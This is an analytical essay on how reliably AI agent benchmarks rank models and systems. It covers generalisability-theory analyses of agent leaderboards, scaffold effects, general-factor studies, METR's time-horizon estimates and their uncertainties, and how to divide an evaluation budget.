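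AI evaluations also have fewer examinees than human tests, and those examinees are more alike. Developers often build new models from old ones, so ten models may provide less information than ten unrelated people. Hardy and colleagues, whose study of agent leaderboards supplies most of the evidence here, count one model run at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. They also point out that the strongest current models are often similar in ability. A benchmark that ranked an earlier, more varied group well may therefore fail to distinguish between the current leaders.

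The scaffold has no close equivalent in a school test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, using four scaffolds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved ten tasks with one scaffold and six with another. It tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a second and came last under a third. Luck could explain these changes in order, because each combination of model and scaffold had only one run and neighbouring models in those three rankings were at most two tasks apart. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop from ten tasks to six, because the other two models also did worst with the same scaffold.

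### Thirty thousand runs on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a group at Princeton University maintains. The runs cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks, and each run ended in a pass or a fail. Most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing, and only nine models attempted all nine benchmarks.

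The researchers applied generalisability theory to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing) instead of the marks. Effects can add up on this scale without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. Squaring the standard deviations they report gives the approximate shares below. Some sources of variation do not affect a ranking when all the models face the same tasks with the same scaffold.

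| Source of variation | Share of total | Affects the ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the benchmark | 31% | No |
| Difficulty of the task within its benchmark | 30% | No |
| Remainder, including luck | 17% | Yes |
| Scaffold and task | 5% | No |
| Model and task | 4% | Yes |
| General level of the scaffold | 3% | No |
| General level of the model | 3% | Yes, as the quantity of interest |
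| Scaffold and benchmark | 2% | No |
| Model, scaffold and benchmark | 2% | Yes |
| Model and benchmark | 1% | Yes |
| Model and scaffold | 1% | Yes |

Lasting differences between models make up only 3% of the total, but most of the rest is difficulty, which is the same for every model and so doesn't affect their ranking. Lasting differences make up 11% of the parts that do affect it. So if an evaluator drew one task at random from these benchmarks and ran every model on it with one scaffold, the coefficient would be about 0.11. The lowest figure in the studies of people was 0.12, for the marine riflemen. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but one task seems to be about as poor a guide to a model's general level as it was to a marine's.

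It is less clear how much of this comes from lasting strengths on particular tasks. Few runs in the data repeat the same task with the same model and scaffold, so the unexplained variation combines luck with any strength a model has on a task when it uses a particular scaffold. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Within individual benchmarks, the main method attributes 1% to 11% of the variation to combinations of model and task, while another method, based on distances between results, attributes 40% to 57%. The second method has no separate category for unexplained variation, so luck inflates its figures, and Hardy and colleagues treat them as an upper bound. Repeating the same tasks could settle the question, and this is much easier to do with agents than with pupils.

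The scaffold also strongly affects which tasks an agent solves. The researchers estimate an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. One scaffold may be better at handling spreadsheets and another at searching the web, even if their average scores are similar.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

A company choosing an agent to buy wants to rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, the buyer benefits, so the score should include that advantage. A researcher comparing how capable the models are wants a ranking that would hold with a different scaffold, and so treats the same advantage as error.

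Hardy and colleagues calculated both kinds of reliability for each benchmark. In the table, the column for systems on one task gives the reliability of a single-task test, derived from their figures, so that it can be compared with the studies of people.

| Benchmark and kind of work | Tasks | Systems | Systems, one task | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard: reproducing published results | 45 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
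| SciCode: scientific programming | 65 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench: data analysis | 102 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline: customer service | 50 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini: software issues | 50 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO: programming contests | 307 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA: general assistance | 165 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
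| AssistantBench: research on the web | 33 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web: using websites | 300 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All nine benchmarks rank complete systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, mainly because they have many tasks. The reliability of a single task is usually between 0.25 and 0.45, compared with 0.12 to 0.32 for the pupils and servicemen. This modest advantage may come from the log-odds scale. If half of all attempts succeed, 0.38 on that scale corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 between pass/fail results on two tasks. So complete systems do not seem much more consistent from task to task than people.

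Reliability for the underlying models ranges from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks, and the number of tasks doesn't explain the differences. Reliability is highest on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks, and lowest on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and by less than 0.01 on four of them.

### Why more tasks of one kind stop helping

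Suppose a developer has trained a model on many airline bookings. Every task in an airline benchmark then gives that model the same advantage. Increasing the number of tasks from fifty to five thousand measures the sum of the model's general ability and its airline advantage more precisely, but no number of airline tasks can separate the two. A software repair benchmark brings different advantages, so averaging scores across the two benchmarks reduces the effect of each advantage. Similarly, a model that happens to suit the scaffold's way of calling tools keeps that advantage on every task until the evaluator tries another scaffold.

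The budget formula from the eight-hour example left this out because it treated tasks as independent draws from one domain. With several benchmarks, equal numbers of tasks from each and a single scaffold, the coefficient for ranking models becomes

s_m / (s_m + s_ms + s_mb/B + s_mt/N)

where B is the number of benchmarks and N the total number of tasks. The pooled estimates from Hardy and colleagues put the variance of lasting differences between models (s_m) at 0.608. The variance of models' advantages with a particular scaffold (s_ms) is 0.130. For advantages on a particular benchmark (s_mb) it is 0.573, which includes advantages that appear only with one scaffold on that benchmark. Task-specific variance, including the remainder (s_mt), is 4.064.

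| Total tasks | All from one benchmark | Spread over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 90 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 900 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.46 | 0.76 |

These results are close to the researchers' projection, in which spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. On these estimates, nine tasks, one from each benchmark, would rank models slightly better than an unlimited number from one benchmark. Once tasks are spread over all nine benchmarks, the scaffold becomes the main limit. Doubling the number of tasks from 90 to 180 would raise the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.74. Running the original 90 again with a second scaffold would take the same number of runs and raise it to 0.81.

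The school results were similar, since testing more pupils on one science task couldn't make up for differences in what schools had taught.

The formula assumes that the benchmarks are equally informative, but these are not. When Hardy and colleagues removed each benchmark in turn, the reliability of the pooled ranking fell most without CORE-Bench Hard. Much of that benchmark's contribution came from runs with a single scaffold designed for it. An evaluator who added nine weak benchmarks would therefore gain less than the formula suggests. As a partial check, the researchers analysed Harbor-Index, a separate collection of difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, and again found that breadth helped. Harbor-Index has only nine models and at most eight tasks from each benchmark.

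### Would a few tasks be enough?

Extra tasks bring little benefit here because these benchmarks already have between 33 and 307, and averaging over them has removed most of the task-specific error. This does not justify using only a few tasks. Task-specific variance is by far the largest component in the formula above, and it adds 0.41 to the error when there are ten tasks, compared with only 0.01 when there are 300.

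A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that cutting τ-bench Airline from 50 tasks to ten would lower its reliability for ranking models from 0.57 to about 0.36. Cutting CORE-Bench Hard from 45 tasks to ten would lower it from 0.84 to about 0.70. Hardy and colleagues also drew small random samples of tasks from all nine benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full set. With five tasks from each benchmark, 45 in all, the same model came first 64% of the time, and models moved by seven places on average. Agreement with a new set of tasks would probably be lower, since each sample was part of the full set.

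Small tests look more promising for comparing complete systems on one kind of work. On seven of the nine benchmarks, ten tasks would give a coefficient of at least 0.80 for this purpose, by the same calculation as the one-task column. This is the best evidence here for a small test, but the tasks seem mostly short, judging by the study's examples. One asks which gyms near a New York park have classes before seven in the morning, and another asks for used Audis sorted by price. The study does not compare tasks by length, so it cannot show whether ten projects of several days each would produce more or less task-specific variation than ten short tasks.

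The estimates for scaffolds are also weak, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues measured agreement between scaffolds by estimating how reliable a ranking is when only the scaffold changes. Reliability was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95). The two benchmarks probably do differ, but agreement on Online-Mind2Web could be anywhere from almost none to a fair amount.

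For some benchmarks, the data contain almost no direct evidence about the effect of scaffolds. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model used both scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and 26 combinations. The low reliabilities for models on these two benchmarks therefore rest largely on the assumptions built into the analysis. The high reliabilities for systems are uncertain for the same reason, since they count differences between scaffolds as real differences between systems. I trust the general conclusion, that scaffolds can limit how reliably models can be ranked, more than the figures for any single benchmark.

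### Success at different kinds of work

Results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, suggest that the kind of work can matter more than its length. For agents working on the company's own research without human help, the estimated success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% on launching them, and 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models. By comparison, the rate in October was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on those that would take four to eight.

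Scores differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* gives OpenAI's figures for August to October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A category such as "analysis" can therefore hide large differences between the jobs within it. An evaluator who sampled three long tasks might draw two monitoring jobs and conclude that agents could do most research work.

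Researchers chose which of these tasks to give to agents, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what its staff delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Monitoring jobs may also be shorter than coding jobs, which would explain part of the gap.

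Even if the kind of work explains the whole gap, the gap is a difference in difficulty, so it matters less for ranking agents than for claims about how much work they can do. Hardy and colleagues found that scores on all nine benchmarks were less reliable as absolute measures than for ranking, and on several benchmarks their reliability as absolute measures stayed near zero.

METR's 2025 comparison of domains accounts for task length by using time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the system is predicted to complete half the time. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems. Two tasks that take a person equally long could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The models in that comparison are now old, but it shows why an evaluator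 can't assume that tasks covering a range of difficulty for people will also do so for AI.

### Is there a general factor?

If one general ability determined success on every task, nearly any task would provide evidence about that ability, and an evaluator could generalise from a few tasks. Psychologists look for such an ability with factor analysis, which tests how many underlying abilities are needed to explain why the same examinees tend to pass the same questions.

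Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied it to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The leaderboard uses six benchmarks of short questions, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The researchers compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor shared by all the benchmarks and a specific factor for its own benchmark. The general factor accounted for much of what the benchmarks had in common, and it rose strongly with model size.

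This favours the view that a few tasks can support a general claim, but the wide range of ability among the models makes a general factor easy to find. A test of children aged six to eighteen would also produce a strong general factor, because older children do better at almost everything. Many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent models. The researchers add that this type of analysis is known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has studied whether it does so for language models.

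Their general factor is also less useful for comparing the best models. When they ranked models by it instead of by the published scores, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A few tasks might be enough to separate strong models from weak ones but still rank the best models in the wrong order.

Some training also seems to improve one ability while weakening another. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to that benchmark and worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. These associations between models don't come from experiments, but they suggest that developers can change a model's profile without changing its general level much.

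For agents, the evidence of a general ability is more mixed. Hardy and colleagues compare how their nine benchmarks rank models by average score. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averages 0.22, and for four pairs it is negative. Ignoring ties, the average means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time. Pupils kept the same order about 60% of the time from one California science task to another, but each benchmark's ranking is based on dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than one.

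Differences in scaffolds account for part of this disagreement. On the pooled estimates, if evaluators could average over unlimited tasks and scaffolds, models' levels on two such benchmarks would correlate at about 0.69, which would indicate a substantial but far from perfect general factor. This figure is very uncertain. Moving only the variance for combinations of model and benchmark across its 95% interval changes the correlation from 0.98 to 0.49.

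The general component seems to carry over to new tests. The researchers estimated each model's general level from their benchmarks, leaving out any that overlapped with four outside benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on those four. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement over the simple average was not statistically clear on any single benchmark. Still, the result fits the idea that agents have a general level that a broad set of tasks can reveal better than any one kind of task.

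A model may have a general level of capability without having a general level of safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used the same theory to test whether five models would keep the same ranking on safety tests if the benchmark or scaffold changed. With four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variation, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark could easily look less safe on another. Five models are too few to establish how common such reversals are, but the results don't support judging a model's general safety from one kind of test.

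## What a few long tasks have shown about AI: METR's time horizon

The tasks in the Princeton data are mostly short, so they can't show how well results on a few long ones generalise. METR's time horizon gives better evidence, because its estimates for the strongest models depend on a few dozen tasks that take people a working day or more. The horizon is how long people take on tasks that METR predicts a system will complete half the time, so it measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

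### From human times to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is four hours if one person needed two hours and another eight. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

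Agents attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the chance is 80% for a task of about 70 minutes, 60% for a six-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. These values are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

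Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This reduces the risk Brennan described, that a test made up of near-copies looks more informative than it is.

METR estimates its margin of error with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data. It draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the margin of error. This margin shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks, but it does not account for errors in the human times or for kinds of work that the suite leaves out.

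A two-hour horizon could mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. METR finds something in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 passed half its attempts in the mixed group, about two-thirds of the variance in its results came from differences between tasks and one-third from luck. Unlimited reruns would then remove only a third of the error variance from running each task once, whereas doubling the number of tasks would halve it. Some of the difference between tasks is difficulty that all models share, so the two-thirds figure isn't a direct estimate of task-specific variation.

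### Why the longest tasks matter most

If a model passes every task up to eight hours, its horizon is probably longer than eight hours, but the evaluator can't tell whether it is 12 hours or 120. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a suite needs tasks that the model fails. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

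The formula gives a rough idea of why the interval is so wide. If n tasks are all about as long as the horizon, each gives one independent pass or fail, and β is known, the standard error of the horizon's natural logarithm is

2 / (β√n)

With 31 tasks and a β of 0.6, a 95% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. Reducing that factor to 1.5 would take about 260 such tasks. The interval is wide partly because the curve is shallow. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the result on any one task gives little information about where the curve crosses 50%.

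Short tasks also affect the estimate, sometimes in an unexpected way. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, including those it had really failed, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80% at shorter tasks and 50% at longer ones. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which brought the two horizons closer together.

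METR also tried other curves and found that reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. It then tested how well each method predicted results on task families it had left out. The best method used the same slope, β, for every model, which suggests there are too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

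### Adding long tasks in January 2026

The original suite had few tasks at the lengths that recent models could manage. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
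| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |

The extra tasks narrowed Opus 4.5's interval, whose top went from more than 11 times the bottom to about four times. The improvement was somewhat larger than the square root of n in the formula would predict from doubling the long tasks alone. But METR had no more reliable information about how long the long tasks take, because only five of the 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before, and researchers estimated the rest.

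Changing the tasks also made the trend from older to newer models steeper. On the new suite, horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Horizons would grow about 21-fold in two years if they doubled every 165 days, and about 48-fold if they doubled every 131 days.

The new doubling time is within the old interval, but this doesn't show that luck in choosing tasks explains the change. METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The January suite would then be more precise but also measure a slightly different quantity. In generalisability theory, METR would have changed the domain as well as the sample.

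METR also changed the scaffold, the software that runs the agents, which can affect how models rank. It ran five models on the original tasks with both versions. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, and METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to luck.

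### Five research tasks and one model

About 15% of the January suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Models might have seen the public tasks during training, so METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

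The RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of this fall. Opus 4.5 had an imperfect record on four of them, averaging a 25% success rate, while Opus 4.6 averaged more than 95% on the same four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considered the high scores legitimate. All four tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation work.

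Leaving the tasks out is therefore not clearly more accurate. If the horizon is meant to cover AI research, it should include optimisation work, and removing these tasks leaves out something Opus 4.6 does unusually well. If it is meant to cover software work more generally, five optimisation tasks may have too much influence. Both figures are well within Lee's interval of 5 to 66 hours. To choose between them, an evaluator has to decide what work the score should describe, which further testing on the same tasks would not settle.

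### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The intervals for two models can overlap widely even when the evaluator has good evidence that one is better. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but it tests them all on the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, and much of that error will cancel out when the evaluator compares two models.

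An estimate of the ratio between two models' time horizons can be more precise than the estimate of either horizon if their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose each horizon has a 95% interval that extends by a factor of 3.2 either way. The interval for the ratio would extend by a factor of 5.3 if the errors were independent, but by only 2.1 if they had a correlation of 0.8.

This reasoning works only for errors that the models share. The RE-Bench tasks helped Opus 4.6 far more than other models, so their effect doesn't disappear in a comparison. With the public tasks included, Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice the 320 minutes that METR had estimated for Opus 4.5 in January, but without them it was only about one and a third times as long. There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was better at these tasks, but the estimate of how much better it was at software work in general depends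 heavily on a few of them.

One could get a better interval for the comparison by repeatedly drawing a new sample of tasks, fitting both models to it, and recording the ratio of their horizons. This would cancel the errors the models share but keep the effect of each model's particular strengths. The interval still wouldn't account for kinds of work missing from the suite.

### How accurate are the human times?

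The horizon also depends on the people METR tests. Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR acknowledges that most of the people it pays attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may therefore be faster than typical professionals. But they start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would, so they may be slower than someone who already knows the project. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job.

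Individual times are also noisy. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that the factor was four for times estimated by researchers. This noise matters most for the longest tasks, because those with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. A model that passes several of these will seem to have a longer horizon than it does.

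METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' horizons might be about 30% too long, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no error to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours shortened recent models' horizons by less, 10% to 15%.

The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined a different problem, which is that METR averages only the successful human attempts. When six people try a task and only the two fastest finish, their average time makes the task look too easy. Allowing for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. The two adjustments correct different errors, so an evaluator can't assume that they cancel out, and there is no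 single corrected figure.

These errors affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every human time should be twice as long, every horizon doubles, but the time horizons take to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that this doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

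An important exception arises if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because its times would then understate the length of hard tasks more than easy ones. Correcting this would lengthen the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones, and so change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data. The result also depends on keeping the same tasks, and METR's January update had already shown that changing them could shift the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

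### When models reach the end of the suite

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence about the task length at which such a model's success rate would fall below half.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. At the same rate, the 260 tasks in the earlier calculation would take more than 16,000 hours and cost over five million dollars. Some people would also fail, and METR would then have to pay more people or rely on an estimate.

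In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that by the end of 2026 models would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks like METR's. The employee made this guess partly because agents had succeeded in February at work that seemed too difficult for them, given their measured horizons. The employee also doubted that colleagues could create enough new tasks of this kind in time to measure such a horizon.

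*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's results on new and harder tasks. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and these were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

These figures don't line up with the old ones. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when METR first tested it in February. If that figure had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. The estimate without public tasks, seven hours and 11 minutes, would have grown to about 41 hours. The measured 27 hours is lower than both. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same human length. In either case,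 the change from 12 hours to 27 is not a good measure of how much models improved over that period.

The November results also don't show that the employee's forecast was wrong, since it was about tasks like the old ones and the new suite is harder. They do show that a forecast about horizons is hard to check, because the tasks that define the measure have to change before the forecast's date arrives.

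### What the judgement tasks can support

All the horizons above come from tasks that a program can score. This could make models look better than they are at other work, because developers can use the same kind of automatic check to train them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has used such checks to improve coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is unclear or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Adding more checkable tasks can't correct for this advantage.

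For its November report, METR therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving at work that is hard to score.

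These results are enough to reject the claim that current models match skilled people in every part of AI research, because the models did worse at one part of it. One closely examined task is more useful for refuting such a claim than a hundred more programming problems.

The results are much weaker evidence that models are bad at judgement in general. Suppose METR had drawn these two tasks at random from all the kinds of judgement that AI research requires. Even if models fell short of people on only 22% of those kinds, they would fall short on both tasks about one time in twenty. METR chose the tasks deliberately, so its results support the general claim even less than results from randomly drawn tasks would.

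METR would need other kinds of judgement task, even if it could include only a few examples of each, to learn whether models can tell which of two experiments is more promising or when a surprising result is a mistake. Having models score a thousand more philosophical arguments would not show either.

The finding about evaluation design also needs a human comparison. Zero useful designs would be stronger evidence of a weakness in the AI system if METR staff found most of their colleagues' proposals useful than if they found only one in twenty useful. In METR's earlier study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of the human work they reviewed, even though the projects had already accepted all of it. When people score open-ended work, an AI system's score is much more informative if the same people also score comparable human work without knowing which is which.

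### Horizons on real work

OpenAI's figures for its own research help check how far METR's results extend to real work. OpenAI reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula gives rough horizons from these rates if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. The 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the October figure. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, but this estimate is fragile because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

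*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison and concludes that METR's chart, and the forecasts based on it, greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. It estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The horizons predicted from a general index of AI capability were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

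Some of this gap comes from differences in how people measure task length. According to the same essay, METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times assume such an expert, a two-hour job at OpenAI could count as 20 hours in METR's suite. That would explain most of the 12-fold gap at 50%. It would leave a three- or four-fold gap at 80%, although the longer horizons there were predicted from the index, not measured on METR's tasks.

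The essay's stronger argument is that the gap is growing. A fixed difference in how people measure time would lengthen METR's horizons by a constant factor without changing their growth rate. Slower growth on real work suggests that improvements on METR's tasks only partly carry over. But the evidence covers less than a year, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder or less clearly defined jobs as the agents improved. If so, success rates would have risen less than the agents' abilities did.

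### Going deeper into a single task

METR has also tested six models on a single task rather than a large suite. The task, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR gave each model an already highly optimised version to start from and let it spend up to $10,000 per run.

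METR measured how much faster each model made the training and what the improvement cost, rather than recording a pass or a fail. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system is better value. The six estimates of this horizon ranged from zero to $3,300.

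Scoring a long task by the size of the improvement gives more information than scoring it pass or fail, but the results had to be checked closely. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used, though many were not very original.

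The table compares this test with METR's January suite, OpenAI's internal work and PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers.

| Test | Tasks | Skilled-human time | Result | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's January 2026 suite | 228 in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | One second to under 30 hours; 31 tasks of at least eight hours | Claude Opus 4.6: 50% horizon of 12 hours | Interval of 5 to 66 hours |
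| PaperBench | 20 machine-learning papers | At least several days each | o1: 26.6% on three papers, against 41.4% for people (2025) | Human comparison covers three papers |
| OpenAI's internal work | Research jobs that staff gave to agents | Two to eight hours | 46% at two to four hours, 35% at four to eight (October 2026) | Staff chose the jobs |
| NanoGPT speedrun | One | About 16 hours per 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5% improvement | One task; human cost very uncertain |

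Their results are on different scales, so an evaluator can't average them or use them to rank models. All four also concern software or AI research, so agreement between them would support a claim about that work but would be little evidence of whether an agent could prepare a legal case or plan a building.

The speedrun has the narrowest domain. A company that wants to train small language models faster could use its result almost directly. The six models' results are less useful for judging whether AI can speed up research in general because, even with $10,000 spent on each run, they can't distinguish research skill from skill at improving this one program.

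## How to divide a fixed evaluation budget

A single task can support a claim about speeding up the NanoGPT program. For a wider claim, an evaluator has to decide how many kinds of task to include, how many tasks of each kind to set, how long to make them and how often to repeat them. Some designs ease the conflict between depth and breadth, but which ones help depends on the claim.

### Start with the claim

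*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two quantities that an agent's score on 30 tasks could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the agent does on those 30 tasks, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks. Error in estimating benchmark accuracy comes only from chance variation between runs, so rerunning the tasks reduces it. The estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on which tasks the evaluator drew. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An evaluator who reports both, each with its own margin of error, follows Messick's distinction between describing a performance and generalising from it.

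The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. The Center for Assessment's *How Much is Enough?*, written for American schools, recommends about six to twelve performance assessments for a stable estimate of a student's performance. It also says that a student who excels on the first few probably needs fewer assessments than a student close to the pass mark. It advises teachers to consider which mistake would be worse.

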